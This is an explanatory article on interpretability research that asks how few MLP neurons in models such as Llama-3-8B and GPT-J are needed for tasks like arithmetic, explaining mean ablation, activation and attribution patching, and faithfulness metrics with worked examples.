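# How few neurons carry a behaviour: keeping a small set of MLP neurons and mean-ablating the rest

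## What is a neuron, and what would it mean for a few of them to carry a behaviour?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Almost all current models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. In Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the MLP layers hold about 70 percent of the eight billion parameters, and each of them contains thousands of neurons.

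Since 2024 several groups have tried to find out how many of those neurons a model needs for a given task. They rank the neurons by importance, keep a small group of the highest-ranked and hold the rest at their average activation, so that the rest carry no information about the prompt. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this for arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68 and found that about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5 percent, were enough for correct answers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model needed only about 200 MLP neurons in total to make a verb agree with its subject.

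Whether the behaviour is located in those neurons depends on what a neuron is and on which of several easily confused meanings of "few" we use.

### From the residual stream to a single neuron

At each position in the text a transformer maintains one vector, the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token itself, and each transformer block then adds two things to it: the output of an attention layer, a, and the output of an MLP layer, m. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, the stream after block i is

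r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾.

After the last block, the model converts the final vector into logits. Layers only add to the stream, so later layers receive the sum of what the earlier ones added.

An MLP layer takes a rescaled copy x of the stream, expands it into a much wider hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down. In a plain MLP, the kind in the older open model GPT-J, the n-th entry of the hidden vector is

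hₙ = σ(kₙ · x + bₙ),

where kₙ is a vector of input weights, bₙ a constant and σ the nonlinear function. Llama models use a gated MLP, which computes two projections and multiplies them:

hₙ = SiLU(gₙ · x) × (uₙ · x).

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. If the gate projection gₙ · x is 2 and the other projection is −1.5, then SiLU(2) is about 1.76 and hₙ is about −2.64. Gated neurons can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

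The last step is the same in both designs. Leaving out a constant, the layer's output is

m = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_N v_N,

where vₙ is a fixed output vector that belongs to neuron n. The neuron is the number hₙ, after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 of them per layer and 32 layers, GPT-J has 16,384 per layer and 28 layers, and by coincidence both products come to 458,752.

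Because the layer's output is a sum over neurons, an ablation that replaces hₙ with a constant c changes that output by exactly (c − hₙ)vₙ. One has to run the model to find the effect on its answer, since every later layer receives the altered stream and may amplify or cancel the change. Nikankin and colleagues also adopt an interpretation of the sum from earlier work by Geva and others, in which a neuron's input weights act as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector is the value that the layer adds when the pattern occurs.

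### Why these coordinates

A vector of 14,336 numbers can be written in infinitely many coordinate systems, and it isn't obvious that the one the software uses deserves any attention. Suppose an MLP had no nonlinearity. We could then rotate the hidden vector by any rotation R and undo the rotation in the down-projection. The network would compute exactly the same function with different "neurons", so what neuron 12 does would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

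The nonlinearity removes that freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, turns the hidden values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, to (0, −1.41), ReLU gives (0, 0). No later rotation can turn that into (1, 0), so rotating the hidden values changes what the network computes. Gating has the same effect because it multiplies coordinate by coordinate.

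Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a coordinate system a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for its directions. They say that a privileged basis encourages meaningful features to line up with single neurons and makes it sensible to ask what a neuron represents, but that features often don't line up this way. By the rotation argument, the residual stream should have no privileged basis. In practice its coordinates are special, and *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Special directions may therefore come from the training algorithm as well as the architecture.

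### Localised and distributed codes

The debate over whether single units represent single things is much older than language models. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes local representations, which give each entity its own computing unit, from distributed ones, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities.

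Part of their argument for distributed codes was efficiency. Each unit responds to a zone in a feature space, and the zones overlap, so the combination of active units shows where a feature lies. With n units, zones of radius r and a space of k dimensions, accuracy grows in proportion to n × rᵏ⁻¹. Doubling the radius in six dimensions therefore makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit becomes less specific. This works only while few features are present at once. The other part was generalisation. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections from its chimpanzee pattern, its output for gorillas also shifts, because the two patterns overlap.

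Hinton and colleagues also ran what amounts to a small ablation experiment. They trained a network with 20 intermediate units to map 20 three-letter words to arbitrary meanings, which it did with 99.9 percent accuracy. Deleting a unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words. The network had enough units for a local code, with one unit per word, but in such a code deleting a unit would have lost one word entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and 83 of those errors were the exact meaning of another word.

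Paul Smolensky made the philosophical version of the case in a chapter of the same collection, edited by Rumelhart and McClelland (1986). Smolensky (1988) favoured the hypothesis that concepts are complex patterns over many units, that each unit belongs to many patterns, and that a single unit is below the level at which concepts apply. He rejected the rival hypothesis that each unit means roughly what a word means.

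"Distributed" covers more than one arrangement, though. Researchers at Anthropic distinguish composition from superposition, using coloured shapes as an example. In composition, one neuron might respond to red and another to triangles, so the two together represent a red triangle while each keeps its own meaning. In superposition, unrelated features share neurons because there are more features than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) accordingly treats superposition as a subtype of distributed representation.

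The toy models of Elhage and colleagues show how the sharing can work. The models are small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it through a ReLU. When the features were present most of the time, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important of five features and dropped the others. When each feature was rare, the network stored extra ones by letting their directions overlap. The simplest arrangement puts two features on one dimension with opposite signs. If only feature A is present, with a value of 0.8, the network stores +0.8, and the ReLU recovers 0.8 for A and 0 for B. If only B is present, with a value of 0.6, the network stores −0.6 and recovers 0.6 for B and 0 for A. The features interfere only when both are present. With these values, the network stores 0.2 and recovers 0.2 for A and 0 for B. If each feature is present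 independently in 5 percent of inputs, both are present in one input in 400.

Superposition would explain why many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, but it remains a hypothesis for large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Features might lie at an angle to the neurons without outnumbering them, or noise in training might have spread them redundantly. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. Work on superposition mostly treats overlap between features as noise to tolerate, but *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) returns to the 1986 argument and suggests that related concepts may overlap because they are related. In that case,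 the side effects are part of how the model generalises.

### Four meanings of "sparse"

A claim that a model is sparse at the level of neurons can mean at least four things:

- Few neurons are active. On a given token most activations are zero or close to it.
- Few weights are nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a handful of others. Some researchers train models under this constraint.
- Few neurons have a large causal effect. Change the neurons one at a time, and only a few of them move the answer much.
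- Few neurons are sufficient. Keep only those, ablate the rest, and the model still does the task.

An active neuron need not matter, since its output vector may point in a direction that is irrelevant to the task. Neither of the last two meanings implies the other, though they seem more closely related and are easy to confuse. A plot in which a few neurons have much higher values than the rest does not show that those few perform the task.

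Suppose a toy model chooses between "are" and "is", and we score it by the logit difference, "are" minus "is". With every neuron at its average, the score is −20. On a plural subject, one strong neuron adds 10 and each of 1,000 weak ones adds 0.05, so the intact model scores −20 + 10 + 50 = 40 and correctly picks "are". The strong neuron has 200 times the effect of any other, so a ranking by effect would put it first. But if we keep only that neuron and mean-ablate the rest, the score is −10 and the model picks "is".

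When neurons duplicate each other, ablating them one at a time can understate what each can do. Suppose ten neurons carry the same signal, +1 for plural and −1 for singular, with an average of 0, and the next layer clips their sum to the range from −1 to 1. For a plural, ablating any one neuron lowers the sum from 10 to 9, which is still clipped to 1, so the ablation has no effect. Yet keeping any one neuron and ablating the other nine also gives 1, so each is sufficient by itself. Transformers have no such clip between layers, but they rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, which can reduce the effect of losing one contribution among many.

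### Sufficiency and necessity

Let T be the set of all neurons in the layers under test, and let S be a subset of T. Let m(S) be the model's score on the task when we ablate every neuron in T except those in S. Then m(T) is the intact model's score, and m(∅) is the score with every neuron in T ablated.

S is sufficient if m(S) is close to m(T), which a keep-only test checks. S is necessary in the strong sense if m(T without S) is close to m(∅), so that ablating S does as much damage as ablating everything. A knockout test checks this. Arora and colleagues call the two measures faithfulness and completeness, and score both on a scale where m(∅) is 0 and m(T) is 1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. In conversation, people often use "necessary" in a weaker sense, to mean that removing S badly hurts performance on the task, whether or not any of that performance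 remains.

In the ten-duplicates example, each neuron is sufficient by itself, and the smallest necessary set is all ten. A keep-only test on one of them would succeed completely, but calling it "the plural neuron" would overlook the other nine.

Whether a set of neurons is sufficient also depends on what else the test leaves intact. In the arithmetic experiment by Nikankin and colleagues, the first MLP layer stays whole, as do a few attention heads that bring the operands to the final position. The 200 neurons per layer are enough only when those components are also present.

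### Ablation in small image classifiers

Researchers ran both tests on much smaller networks before trying them on language models. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained fully connected classifiers on three standard sets of small images. They ranked the neurons by how much information each one's output gives about the image's class, then ablated them cumulatively from the bottom or the top of the ranking, mostly by setting outputs to zero. They preferred this to removing neurons one at a time because their networks were so redundant that losing one neuron often made no difference.

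Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, had 250 neurons in its third hidden layer. About 70 of them were enough for full performance, and removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, so the set was both sufficient and necessary. This is because most of the other neurons in that layer appear to have been inactive. In the fourth layer, which had 500 neurons, the 100 top-ranked neurons were sufficient, but disabling the network required removing about 250. The keep-only test alone would therefore have missed more than half of that layer's useful neurons.

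The ranking itself can be misleading. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two binary neurons that are each uninformative about the class alone, although the class depends on whether they agree. A measure that scores neurons individually gives both a zero, even though the network needs both. They also found that ranking neurons within a layer worked, but ranking them across layers did not. Neurons in the deeper layer were individually more informative but also more redundant, so with a single ranking for the whole network, the first layer's general-purpose neurons were removed early and performance collapsed.

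### What each picture predicts

Suppose someone ablates 99 percent of the neurons in a layer. If the signal for a task is concentrated in one small set, the result depends on whether that set is kept. If the signal is spread evenly over the layer, the result is poor whichever neurons are kept. For example, a pattern with equal weight on all 14,336 neurons of a Llama-3-8B layer keeps only 1.4 percent of its strength when 200 of them remain. If the signal is duplicated across several sets, the result is a mixture of these two cases.

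| Where the signal for the task is | Keep the top 1% | Remove the top 1% | Keep a random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one small set | Task survives | Task fails | Task fails |
| In many small sets, each with a full copy | Task survives | Little change | Task survives if a full copy is included |
| Evenly over the whole layer | Signal nearly gone | Little change | Same as keeping the top 1% |

The first column doesn't distinguish between one small set of neurons that carries the behaviour and many sets that each carry a copy. It can also make a behaviour that is spread evenly across neurons look concentrated in a few, if the score only records which of two logits is higher. Neurons that carry 1.4 percent of the signal still push in the right direction, and with everything else held constant, that may be enough to make the correct logit higher.

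A clean result in the top row would largely fit the view in Hinton and colleagues' 1986 chapter. They expected different modules to handle different kinds of thing, with distributed patterns inside each module, and described their representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Two hundred neurons in each of sixteen layers is 3,200 neurons, 160 times as many as their word network had in its middle layer. If a keep-only test succeeds with 3,200 neurons, they could be 3,200 separate detectors or one module with a thoroughly distributed code inside it.

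## How is the test run, from ranking the neurons to ablating the rest?

Researchers running a keep-only test must choose which prompts to use, how to rank the neurons, how many to keep and how to measure the result, and few groups make the same choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices, including which components to ablate, at which token positions and with what values. It compares seven earlier studies of language models, and no two made all six choices the same way.

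### Choosing the prompts

Nikankin and colleagues used prompts of four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =". Both operands and the answer had to be single tokens, so that one prediction gave the whole answer. For each of the four operators, they sampled 100 prompts to find the important components and another 100 to evaluate them. Arora and colleagues used pairs of sentence openings, one with a plural subject and one with a singular subject. For example, "The parents" should continue with "are", and "The parent" with "is". They ranked neurons on 300 pairs and tested the selection on 40 others. The split matters because ranking several hundred thousand neurons on a few hundred prompts will put some near the top by chance.

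Nikankin and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answers correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) did the same for their patching experiments in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. When the model answers wrongly, there is no correct behaviour to locate. The filter also makes the intact model's accuracy 100 percent by construction, so the results describe only how the model produces correct answers. GPT-J solved just 9 percent of the subtraction problems in Nikankin and colleagues' range, so a subtraction circuit for GPT-J describes only how it solves that 9 percent.

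### Scoring a neuron by activation patching

To find out how much one neuron matters, we can change its activation and see what happens to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues do this by activation patching. They take a prompt p with answer r, say "226 − 68 =" and 158, and a random second prompt p′ with a different answer r′, say "21 + 17 =" and 38. They run the model on p′ and store the neuron's activation. Then they run it on p, overwrite the neuron with the stored value and let the later layers compute as usual. The score compares the probabilities of the two answers before the patch, P, and after it, P*:

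E(r, r′) = ½ × [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ].

E rises when the patch makes 38 likelier or 158 less likely. Suppose the probability of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and that of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.02. Both fractions are then 1, and so is E. Because the formula divides by probabilities, a very small probability can dominate E. If 38 had gone from 0.0001 to 0.001, its fraction would have been 9, although the model would still almost never answer 38. Nikankin and colleagues average E over prompts and report that the most effective components stay the same with logits instead of probabilities.

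The choice of p′ determines what the score can detect, since a patch changes only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds components that deal with the language. In arithmetic, a neuron that only signals that a number comes next has about the same activation on both prompts, so it scores close to zero however much the model depends on it.

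The direction of the patch matters too. Nikankin and colleagues copy from p′ into p, which tests whether the model needs the neuron's own activation. Copying from p into p′ instead tests whether that activation brings back the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two directions on simple logic gates. If an output requires both A and B, spoiling either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough, spoiling one has no effect, but restoring one brings the output back. So a ranking based on spoiling one neuron at a time would overlook all ten duplicate plural neurons described earlier.

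More generally, the effects of single components need not add up to the effect of the group. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested this on whole MLP layers of GPT-2 XL with factual prompts. Restoring 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers together had a peak effect 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects, respectively. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses the problem mathematically for idealised connections between components. If the connections are affine (linear plus a constant), patching one site at a time cannot detect 30 percent of the dimensions in a class of cubic functions of two sites, or 71.4 percent with five sites.

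### Estimating the scores from gradients

Exact patching takes one run of the model per neuron and prompt. GPT-J has 458,752 neurons, and Kantamneni and Tegmark judged that patching them all would cost too much. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give a more extreme example: on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neurons to patch, if each position counts separately. Both groups turn to attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients:

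effect of the patch ≈ (h′ₙ − hₙ) × ∂m/∂hₙ.

Here m is the score that measures the behaviour, hₙ is the neuron's activation on p, and h′ₙ is its activation on p′. The gradient ∂m/∂hₙ is the rate at which m changes with hₙ during the run on p. If the activation is 3 on p and 0.5 on p′, and the gradient is 2, the estimated effect is 2 × (0.5 − 3) = −5. Two forward runs give all the activations and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so one prompt pair is enough to estimate every neuron's effect. Arora and colleagues use two refinements of this estimate, integrated gradients and RelP.

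The estimate treats the rest of the model as linear, and Kramár and colleagues found two common ways this can make it miss important components. One is that the gradient is close to zero wherever a function is flat, even if a larger change would move the input out of the flat region. They saw this mostly in the inputs to attention, where an attention weight near 0 or 1 barely responds to small changes. For MLP neurons, they reduce the problem by using the activation after the nonlinearity, so the estimate doesn't have to approximate the nonlinearity too.

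The other is cancellation. Suppose a neuron adds 1.00 to the score directly and subtracts 0.90 through its influence on later layers, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by a tenth, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. To address this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

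Overestimating a neuron's effect does little harm, because one can patch the top-ranked neurons to measure their effects exactly and drop those that don't matter. But a neuron whose effect is underestimated can rank too low to be checked this way. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random subsets of the components, which gives a statistical upper limit on the effect of anything the ranking missed.

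Two papers from 2026 explore ways to correct attribution patching with less compute. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes scoring the reliability of each estimate and applying a second-order correction, which accounts for curvature, only to the doubtful ones. The correction remains practical to compute in models with more than 8 billion parameters. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80 percent of the error to four components, so a few exact patches could remove most of it.

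### Keeping the top k and ablating the rest

The simplest way to select neurons is to sort them by score and keep the top k, either within each layer or across the whole model. Nikankin and colleagues rank within each layer and keep the same number in each. Kantamneni and Tegmark rank across layers, so layers that matter more contribute more neurons. Arora and colleagues also rank across layers, and they count a neuron at two token positions as two units.

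Let T again be the set of neurons under test and S the set to keep. For every neuron n in T that is not in S, the experimenter replaces hₙ with its mean μₙ over a reference set of prompts. Nikankin and colleagues computed the means over all problems with operands from 0 to 300, including those the model gets wrong, so that each operator had the same number of problems. As Miller and colleagues point out, mean ablation deletes information that varies across the reference set and preserves what is constant. The ablated neurons can therefore still indicate that the text is arithmetic and that a number comes next, but they no longer carry information that distinguishes 226 − 68 from 21 + 17.

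The model recomputes the kept neurons' activations in this run. A kept neuron in layer 25 reads a residual stream that ablations in earlier layers have already altered, so its activation may differ from its value in the intact model. This makes a keep-only test stricter than restoring activations in a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". If we copy that neuron's activation into a run on random words, the model predicts "Prize" again, even though the head had nothing useful to carry in that run. In a keep-only test, the neuron has to compute its activation from its input, so the head must work too.

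T rarely covers the whole model. Nikankin and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the correct answer from the residual stream after each layer, and ablated neurons only in the range of layers where the classifiers succeeded. The range starts at layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, 39 of 80 in Llama-3-70B, 14 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and 17 of 28 in GPT-J.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A keep-only test measures faithfulness, and a knockout test measures completeness. With m(S) again as the score when S is kept, and T∖S as T without S, the formulas are

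faithfulness(S) = (m(S) − m(∅)) / (m(T) − m(∅)),

completeness(S) = (m(T∖S) − m(∅)) / (m(T) − m(∅)).

Both depend on the baseline m(∅). Nikankin and colleagues compute theirs with every component, including the attention heads, set to its mean. They leave the heads and early layers intact when they test a circuit, so the score can be above zero even if the circuit contains no middle- or late-layer neurons.

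The result also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Arora and colleagues average the differences over all prompts and then divide. Suppose the baseline is 0, the intact model scores 10 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the ablated model scores 8 and 2. Averaging first gives 10/11, or 0.91. Dividing first gives 0.8 and 2, which average 1.4.

Miller and colleagues found a discrepancy of this kind in a well-known circuit of GPT-2 attention heads that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Dividing first gave substantially higher scores. The middle half of the scores for single prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but failed to match it on many individual prompts.

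### One layer, worked through

The effect of mean ablation is easiest to see in a model with one MLP layer whose output feeds straight into the score. Let wₙ be the readout weight of neuron n, meaning the amount that one unit of its activation adds to the score. The intact model scores

m(T) = Σ wₙhₙ, summed over all neurons.

If we keep S and set the other neurons to their means, the score is

m(S) = Σ wₙhₙ (over S) + Σ wₙμₙ (over the rest).

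Now add wₙμₙ for each kept neuron to the right-hand sum and subtract it from the left-hand one:

m(S) = Σ wₙμₙ (over all neurons) + Σ wₙ(hₙ − μₙ) (over S).

The ablated model's output is therefore the all-means output, m(∅), plus the weighted deviations of the kept neurons from their means. Faithfulness is the kept neurons' share of the total deviation. Here is an example with five neurons:

| Neuron | Weight w | Activation h | Mean μ | w × h | w × μ | w × (h − μ) |
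|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 21.7 | 14.37 | 7.33 |

The full score is 21.7 and the all-means score is 14.37. If we keep neurons 1 and 2, the score is 14.37 + 5 + 2.25 = 21.62, and faithfulness is 7.25/7.33, or 0.99. If we set the other neurons to zero instead of their means, the same pair gives 6 + 3 = 9 out of 21.7, or 0.41.

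The difference comes almost entirely from neuron 5. It contributes more to the score than the other four neurons together, but its activation on this prompt is the same as on the average prompt. Mean ablation therefore preserves its contribution, even though the neuron isn't counted as kept. So "two neurons are enough" is a claim about what distinguishes this prompt from the average one. The mean activations supply the other 14.37 points, about two-thirds of the score.

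Accuracy would be useless as a measure in this example because, if a positive score means that the model picks the right answer, it does so even with no neurons kept. A balanced reference set helps to prevent this. When singular and plural subjects are equally common, the means cannot favour the right verb for both. Accuracy at k = 0 is still worth reporting.

The knockout test is also redundant in a linear model. If we set neurons 1 and 2 to their means and leave the rest alone, the score is 14.45 and completeness is 0.01, which is 1 minus the faithfulness. In a transformer, later layers respond nonlinearly to what the ablated neurons add, so completeness can differ from 1 minus the faithfulness, and we have to run both tests.

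### Which score to use

So far m could be any measure of performance, but the choice can decide the result. Suppose the correct answer is 158. The intact model gives logits of 20 to 158, 17 to 148 and 10 to 168, and after ablation they are 12, 10 and 12.5. If these are the only three tokens, the common metrics come out as follows:

| Metric | Definition | Intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Logit of 158 minus logit of 148 | 3 | 2 |
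| Correct over maximal logit | Logit of 158 divided by the largest logit | 1 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy | 1 if 158 has the largest logit, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| KL divergence | Σ P ln(P/Q), where P and Q are the intact and ablated probabilities | 0 | 0.93 |

**Logit difference** is the metric that Arora and colleagues use and that Heimersheim and Nanda trust most when metrics disagree. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so each one's contribution to a logit difference is roughly additive, and small contributions remain visible. Probabilities are not additive in this way. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference ignores every token outside the chosen pair, so it doesn't show that 168 has overtaken 158. It can also increase because the wrong answer's logit falls, which may be a sign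 of general damage to the model.

Nikankin and colleagues use the **correct logit divided by the maximal logit** as a stand-in for accuracy. The ratio alone is somewhat arbitrary, because adding 100 to every logit changes it from 0.96 to 0.996 while leaving the probabilities the same. Measuring it against the baseline largely removes this problem. Suppose that with everything at its mean, the correct logit is 5 and the largest is 12.5. Faithfulness is then (0.96 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.93, with or without the extra 100. Yet this model still gives the wrong answer, 168, so a high faithfulness shows only that the correct answer's logit is close to the largest.

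Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using **accuracy** to rank components, because many may contribute but only the one that pushes the answer over the threshold gets credit. They consider it a good fit for the final test, where we want to know whether the model gets the answer right. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose accuracy after finding that mean-ablating some of GPT-J's neurons raised the average logit difference but lowered accuracy. They suspect that the ablation boosted the right answer a lot on some prompts and not at all on others, but they did not investigate further.

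**KL divergence** compares the whole distribution over next tokens, so it penalises any departure from the intact model, including improvements and changes unrelated to the task.

That penalty on improvements is useful because some components work against the right answer. In the five-neuron example, keeping every neuron except number 4 gives 21.72, slightly more than the intact model's value, so faithfulness is above 1. If a selection leaves many such neurons at their means, the gain can hide the loss of useful ones. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. Some metrics also fail to detect these components. Zhang and Nanda looked for two attention heads in GPT-2 that lower the right name's logit. They found both using logit difference but only one using probability. The right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that.

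### The curve, and a random set for comparison

Researchers repeat the run for different values of k and plot performance against circuit size. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a trade-off between the two, in which recovering 80 percent of performance with 1 percent of the components is more impressive than recovering 90 percent with 10 percent. The number of neurons needed depends on how much performance we decide is enough.

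The result also depends on the parts of the model that stay intact. Attention still moves information between positions, although Nikankin and colleagues keep only the heads in their circuit and mean-ablate the others. MLP layers before the tested range work in full, as do the neurons at all other positions if the test covers only the final one. The residual stream carries the output of these parts past the ablated layers, since the ablation changes only what those layers add.

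Because so much of the model is left intact, a random set of neurons might do well too. In the one-layer model, a random set containing a fraction f of the neurons recovers, on average, a fraction f of the total deviation. The ten possible pairs in the example have an average faithfulness of 0.40, against 0.99 for the best pair. For 200 neurons out of 14,336, the expected value is 0.014. A real model could give a much higher figure, especially if the metric is accuracy and the intact parts already bring the right answer close to the top. A score of 0.95 for the top 200 neurons means much more if a random 200 score 0.02 than if they score 0.80.

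The minimum control is therefore a random set with the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set. This control is easy to beat, because most neurons in a random draw may be inactive on the task or irrelevant to it. A stricter control draws from neurons that are active on the same prompts, or takes the next k in the ranking. Nikankin and colleagues used a strict control in one knockout experiment. They compared ablating the arithmetic neurons whose patterns match a given problem with ablating an equal number chosen at random from those whose patterns do not match it.

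## How few neurons does arithmetic need?

Arithmetic suits the keep-only test because each problem has one right answer, which in many models is a single token. Nikankin and colleagues ran the test on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They first looked for a circuit made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, then asked how many neurons in those layers the circuit needs.

### From whole layers to 200 neurons

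Patching Llama-3-8B one component at a time showed that the MLP layers affected the answer more than the attention heads did. The first MLP layer mattered at the positions of the operands and the operator, while the middle and late layers mattered at the final position, where the model produces the answer. Very few of the model's 1,024 heads mattered. Keeping every MLP layer whole but only the important heads gave an average faithfulness of 0.96. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90.

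Three of these heads appear in the circuits for all four operators. One copies the first operand to the final position, one copies the second, and one copies the operator. When Nikankin and colleagues blocked attention from moving anything into those three source positions before the heads copied from them, the circuit worked just as well. So each head delivers information about a single token, and the model must combine the operands and operator at the final position.

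They tested for this combining in the layers where their linear classifiers, or probes, could predict the answer. They trained a separate probe for each layer and position to pick one of 1,000 possible answers, on 80 percent of the correctly solved prompts, and evaluated it on the rest. In Llama-3-8B, the probes succeeded only at the final position, and only from layer 16 on. The paper gives this range as 16 to 32, but the numbering starts at 0, so the range contains 16 layers.

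| Model | Tested range | Layers in range | Neurons in range | Intact accuracy: + | − | × | ÷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16 to 32 | 16 | 229,376 | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama-3-70B | 39 to 80 | 41 | 1,175,552 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 14 to 32 | 18 | 294,912 | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 17 to 28 | 11 | 180,224 | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

They then patched the neurons in these layers one by one, separately for each operator, and found that very few had a large effect. In Llama-3-8B, 200 neurons per layer were enough. That is 1.4 percent of a layer, which the paper rounds to 1.5. Over 16 layers, it comes to 3,200 neurons per operator, or 0.7 percent of all the neurons in the model.

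The figure of 200 is for Llama-3-8B. For the other three models, the paper plots the same kind of curve and describes the required neurons as a sparse subset, but gives no number. The differences between models in the accuracy columns also make the replication uneven. Llama-3-70B is good at most of these problems, so its circuit explains a real skill. Pythia-6.9B solves only 4 percent of the subtractions. It does much better at division, but Nikankin and colleagues note that half of the permitted division problems have the answer 0.

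The boundary at layer 16 is also uncertain. A probe shows where a linear classifier can read the answer, but the model may have started working on it earlier in a form that the classifier cannot read. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) trained probes on the same model and placed the onset at layer 19, the first layer with more than 50 percent accuracy, although they too tested neurons from layer 16 on. Their probes had fewer than eight training prompts per possible answer, which may explain the later onset. For multiplication, seven of the 20 heads in the circuit are in layer 16 or above, so attention is still moving information while the MLP layers are producing the answer.

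### The first layer and the ones in between

Arithmetic also needs few neurons in the first MLP layer. Nikankin and colleagues repeated the test with the top 1 percent of neurons in each middle and late layer, and varied how many they kept in the first layer, ranking those by their effect at the operand and operator positions. Again, about 1 percent, or some 143 neurons, was enough for high faithfulness. Unlike the late layers, the first layer can only add information about each number or operator by itself, because none of the circuit's heads has yet moved anything between positions.

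Both tests left layers 1 to 15 intact. These layers contain 215,040 neurons, almost half of those in Llama-3-8B. Most of them may be irrelevant to arithmetic, but neither test shows this.

### One percent of GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark fill part of this gap by ranking neurons across all 28 layers of GPT-J at the final position. Their narrower task was addition with operands from 0 to 99. They put the instruction "Output ONLY a number." before each problem because the models did much better with instructions than with the bare sum. GPT-J solved 80.5 percent of the 10,000 problems, compared with 23 percent of the additions in Nikankin and colleagues' wider range.

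GPT-J still completed 80 percent of the prompts correctly after all but the 4,587 neurons with the largest estimated effects (1 percent of the total) were mean-ablated. If this test, like the patching experiments, used only prompts that the intact model gets right, the ablation lowered accuracy from 100 to 80 percent.

Most of the kept neurons are in the later layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark ranked MLP layers by effect and patched more and more of them together until they recovered 95 percent of the effect of patching all 28. This took eleven layers (14 to 27, except 15, 24 and 25). Almost 75 percent of the 4,587 neurons are in those eleven layers, about 310 per layer, or 1.9 percent of each layer's neurons. The other 17 layers have about 70 each, or 0.4 percent. So the early layers do contribute at the final position, but with few neurons each. The uneven spread also suggests that keeping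 the same number in every layer, as Nikankin and colleagues did, uses more neurons than necessary, because some layers probably need more than 200 and others fewer.

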